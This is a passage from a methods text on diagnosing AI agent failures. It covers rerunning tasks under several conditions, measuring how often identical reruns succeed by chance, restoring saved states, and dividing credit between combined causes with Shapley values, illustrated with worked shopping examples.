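The remedy is to run every task under every condition, even after the agent passes one. Four conditions give 16 possible patterns of passes and failures. Only five fit the staircase in the table: the agent passes everywhere, fails everywhere, or starts to pass at one of the three later steps and continues to pass. An agent that passes with the passage, fails with the preference and passes with the value does not fit. If many tasks look like this, the four categories describe the agent's failures poorly. The number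 of failures in each category also depends on the order of the tests, because such a task counts as a retrieval failure if testing starts with the passage and as an application failure if it starts with the preference.

### When the same run gives a different result

Some failed runs would succeed if the agent tried again without any help. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often this happens in simulated office work. They took 78 failures on tasks that the agent had also failed in at least two of three fresh attempts. They restored each run to an earlier point and let the agent repeat its own action and continue. In 16 of the 78 cases, the agent succeeded in at least two of five continuations. They also cite an earlier study in which unguided reruns repaired 6.9% of failures.

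In the worked example, suppose that six of the 60 failures would pass on an identical rerun. If the researcher reruns only the failures, the passage will seem to have fixed those six, and the count of retrieval failures will rise from 12 to 18. Rerunning all 100 tasks avoids this bias because, on average, six of the original successes will fail, so chance alone will leave the total number of successes at 40.

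Feng and colleagues do not report rerunning their 722 failed cases with nothing changed. If 6.9% of them had passed on a rerun by chance, that would be about 50 cases, equal to more than a fifth of the number classed as retrieval failures. The true number is probably lower because they set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness. AdaptArena used a temperature of 1.0, but it ran all 480 tasks in each condition, and chance could not produce gaps of 50 points.

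Canale and Soulis deal with the problem by subtracting a placebo. Adapted to supplied information, their score for one task is

Effect = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(with the added piece) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(unchanged)

where Yⱼ is 1 if run j succeeds and 0 if it fails, and k is the number of runs of each kind. They use k = 5. If an agent passes a task in one of five unchanged runs and four of five runs with the passage, the effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Adding up these effects over all the tasks gives the number of failures that the passage prevents, and nobody has to force an unstable task into a single category.

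Restarting a simulated app from a saved state halfway through a task can change how it behaves. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. With fixed random seeds, five restored copies of each state always behaved alike. But they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved file did not record the position of the random number generator. Researchers who compared only the copies would have missed this. The final results happened to be the same in every case, and no language model took part, so the experiment does not show how much such differences would affect an agent.

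A restart can also come too late to test whether the agent would have avoided a mistake. If the agent has already put expensive toner in the cart, telling it about the budget tests whether it will correct the mistake. To test avoidance, the researcher has to restart from a point before the agent chose a shop.

### When a fact also draws attention

The 18 comprehension failures in the example disappear when the agent is given the preference in a sentence. That sentence states what the user likes, and it also signals that the preference matters now. An agent that had understood the passage but not connected it with the booking would succeed with the signal alone.

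Position and form can change how a model treats identical words. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which models saw the same false claim either as their own earlier thought or as a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. Moving a preference from the middle of an old conversation to a line above the request might increase its influence in the same way.

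An extra rerun can show whether the agent overlooked the preferences in the passage or failed to interpret them. The agent gets the passage again, with an instruction to take account of any preferences in it, but isn't told what they are. If it passes 61 tasks instead of 52, nine of the 18 failures were due to inattention, and only the other nine required someone to interpret the passage for it. It is also useful to run the tasks with a true but irrelevant preference in the same position, such as the traveller's taste in films. If this also raises the score, the agent is responding to the presence of a personal note and not to its content.

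### When two causes combine

Suppose the agent that ordered the toner had not inferred that the man wanted low prices and also had no information about which shop was cheap. It will get the order right only if it is given both the preference and a guide to the shops. A researcher who supplies them one at a time will therefore see the order corrected only after the second, and will credit whichever that was.

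In another invented test, 100 shopping tasks give these results:

| | No guide to the tools | Guide to the tools |
|---|---|---|
| No preference supplied | 40 | 45 |
| Preference supplied | 70 | 85 |

If the preference is added first, it appears to fix 30 failures and the guide another 15. If the guide is added first, it appears to fix five and the preference another 40. The total is 45 either way, but ten of the fixes are credited to whichever is added second. That ten is the number of failures that need both additions, minus the number that either would fix alone.

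*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for finding the step that caused a failure, divides such credit using Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every possible order. Here the preference gets (30 + 40) / 2 = 35 and the guide gets (15 + 5) / 2 = 10. With two causes, this is how the four-version design calculates the profile and environment effects. The averages are fair in that they don't depend on the order, but they don't show the ten failures that neither repair would fix alone, so a developer also needs to look at the four totals. So far, the method has passed tests only on synthetic examples with known causes.

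Each additional cause tested doubles the number of conditions. Testing two causes takes four versions of every task, and testing five takes 32. If each version is run five times, 100 tasks with 32 versions each require 16,000 runs. Researchers therefore have to choose in advance which few causes to test.
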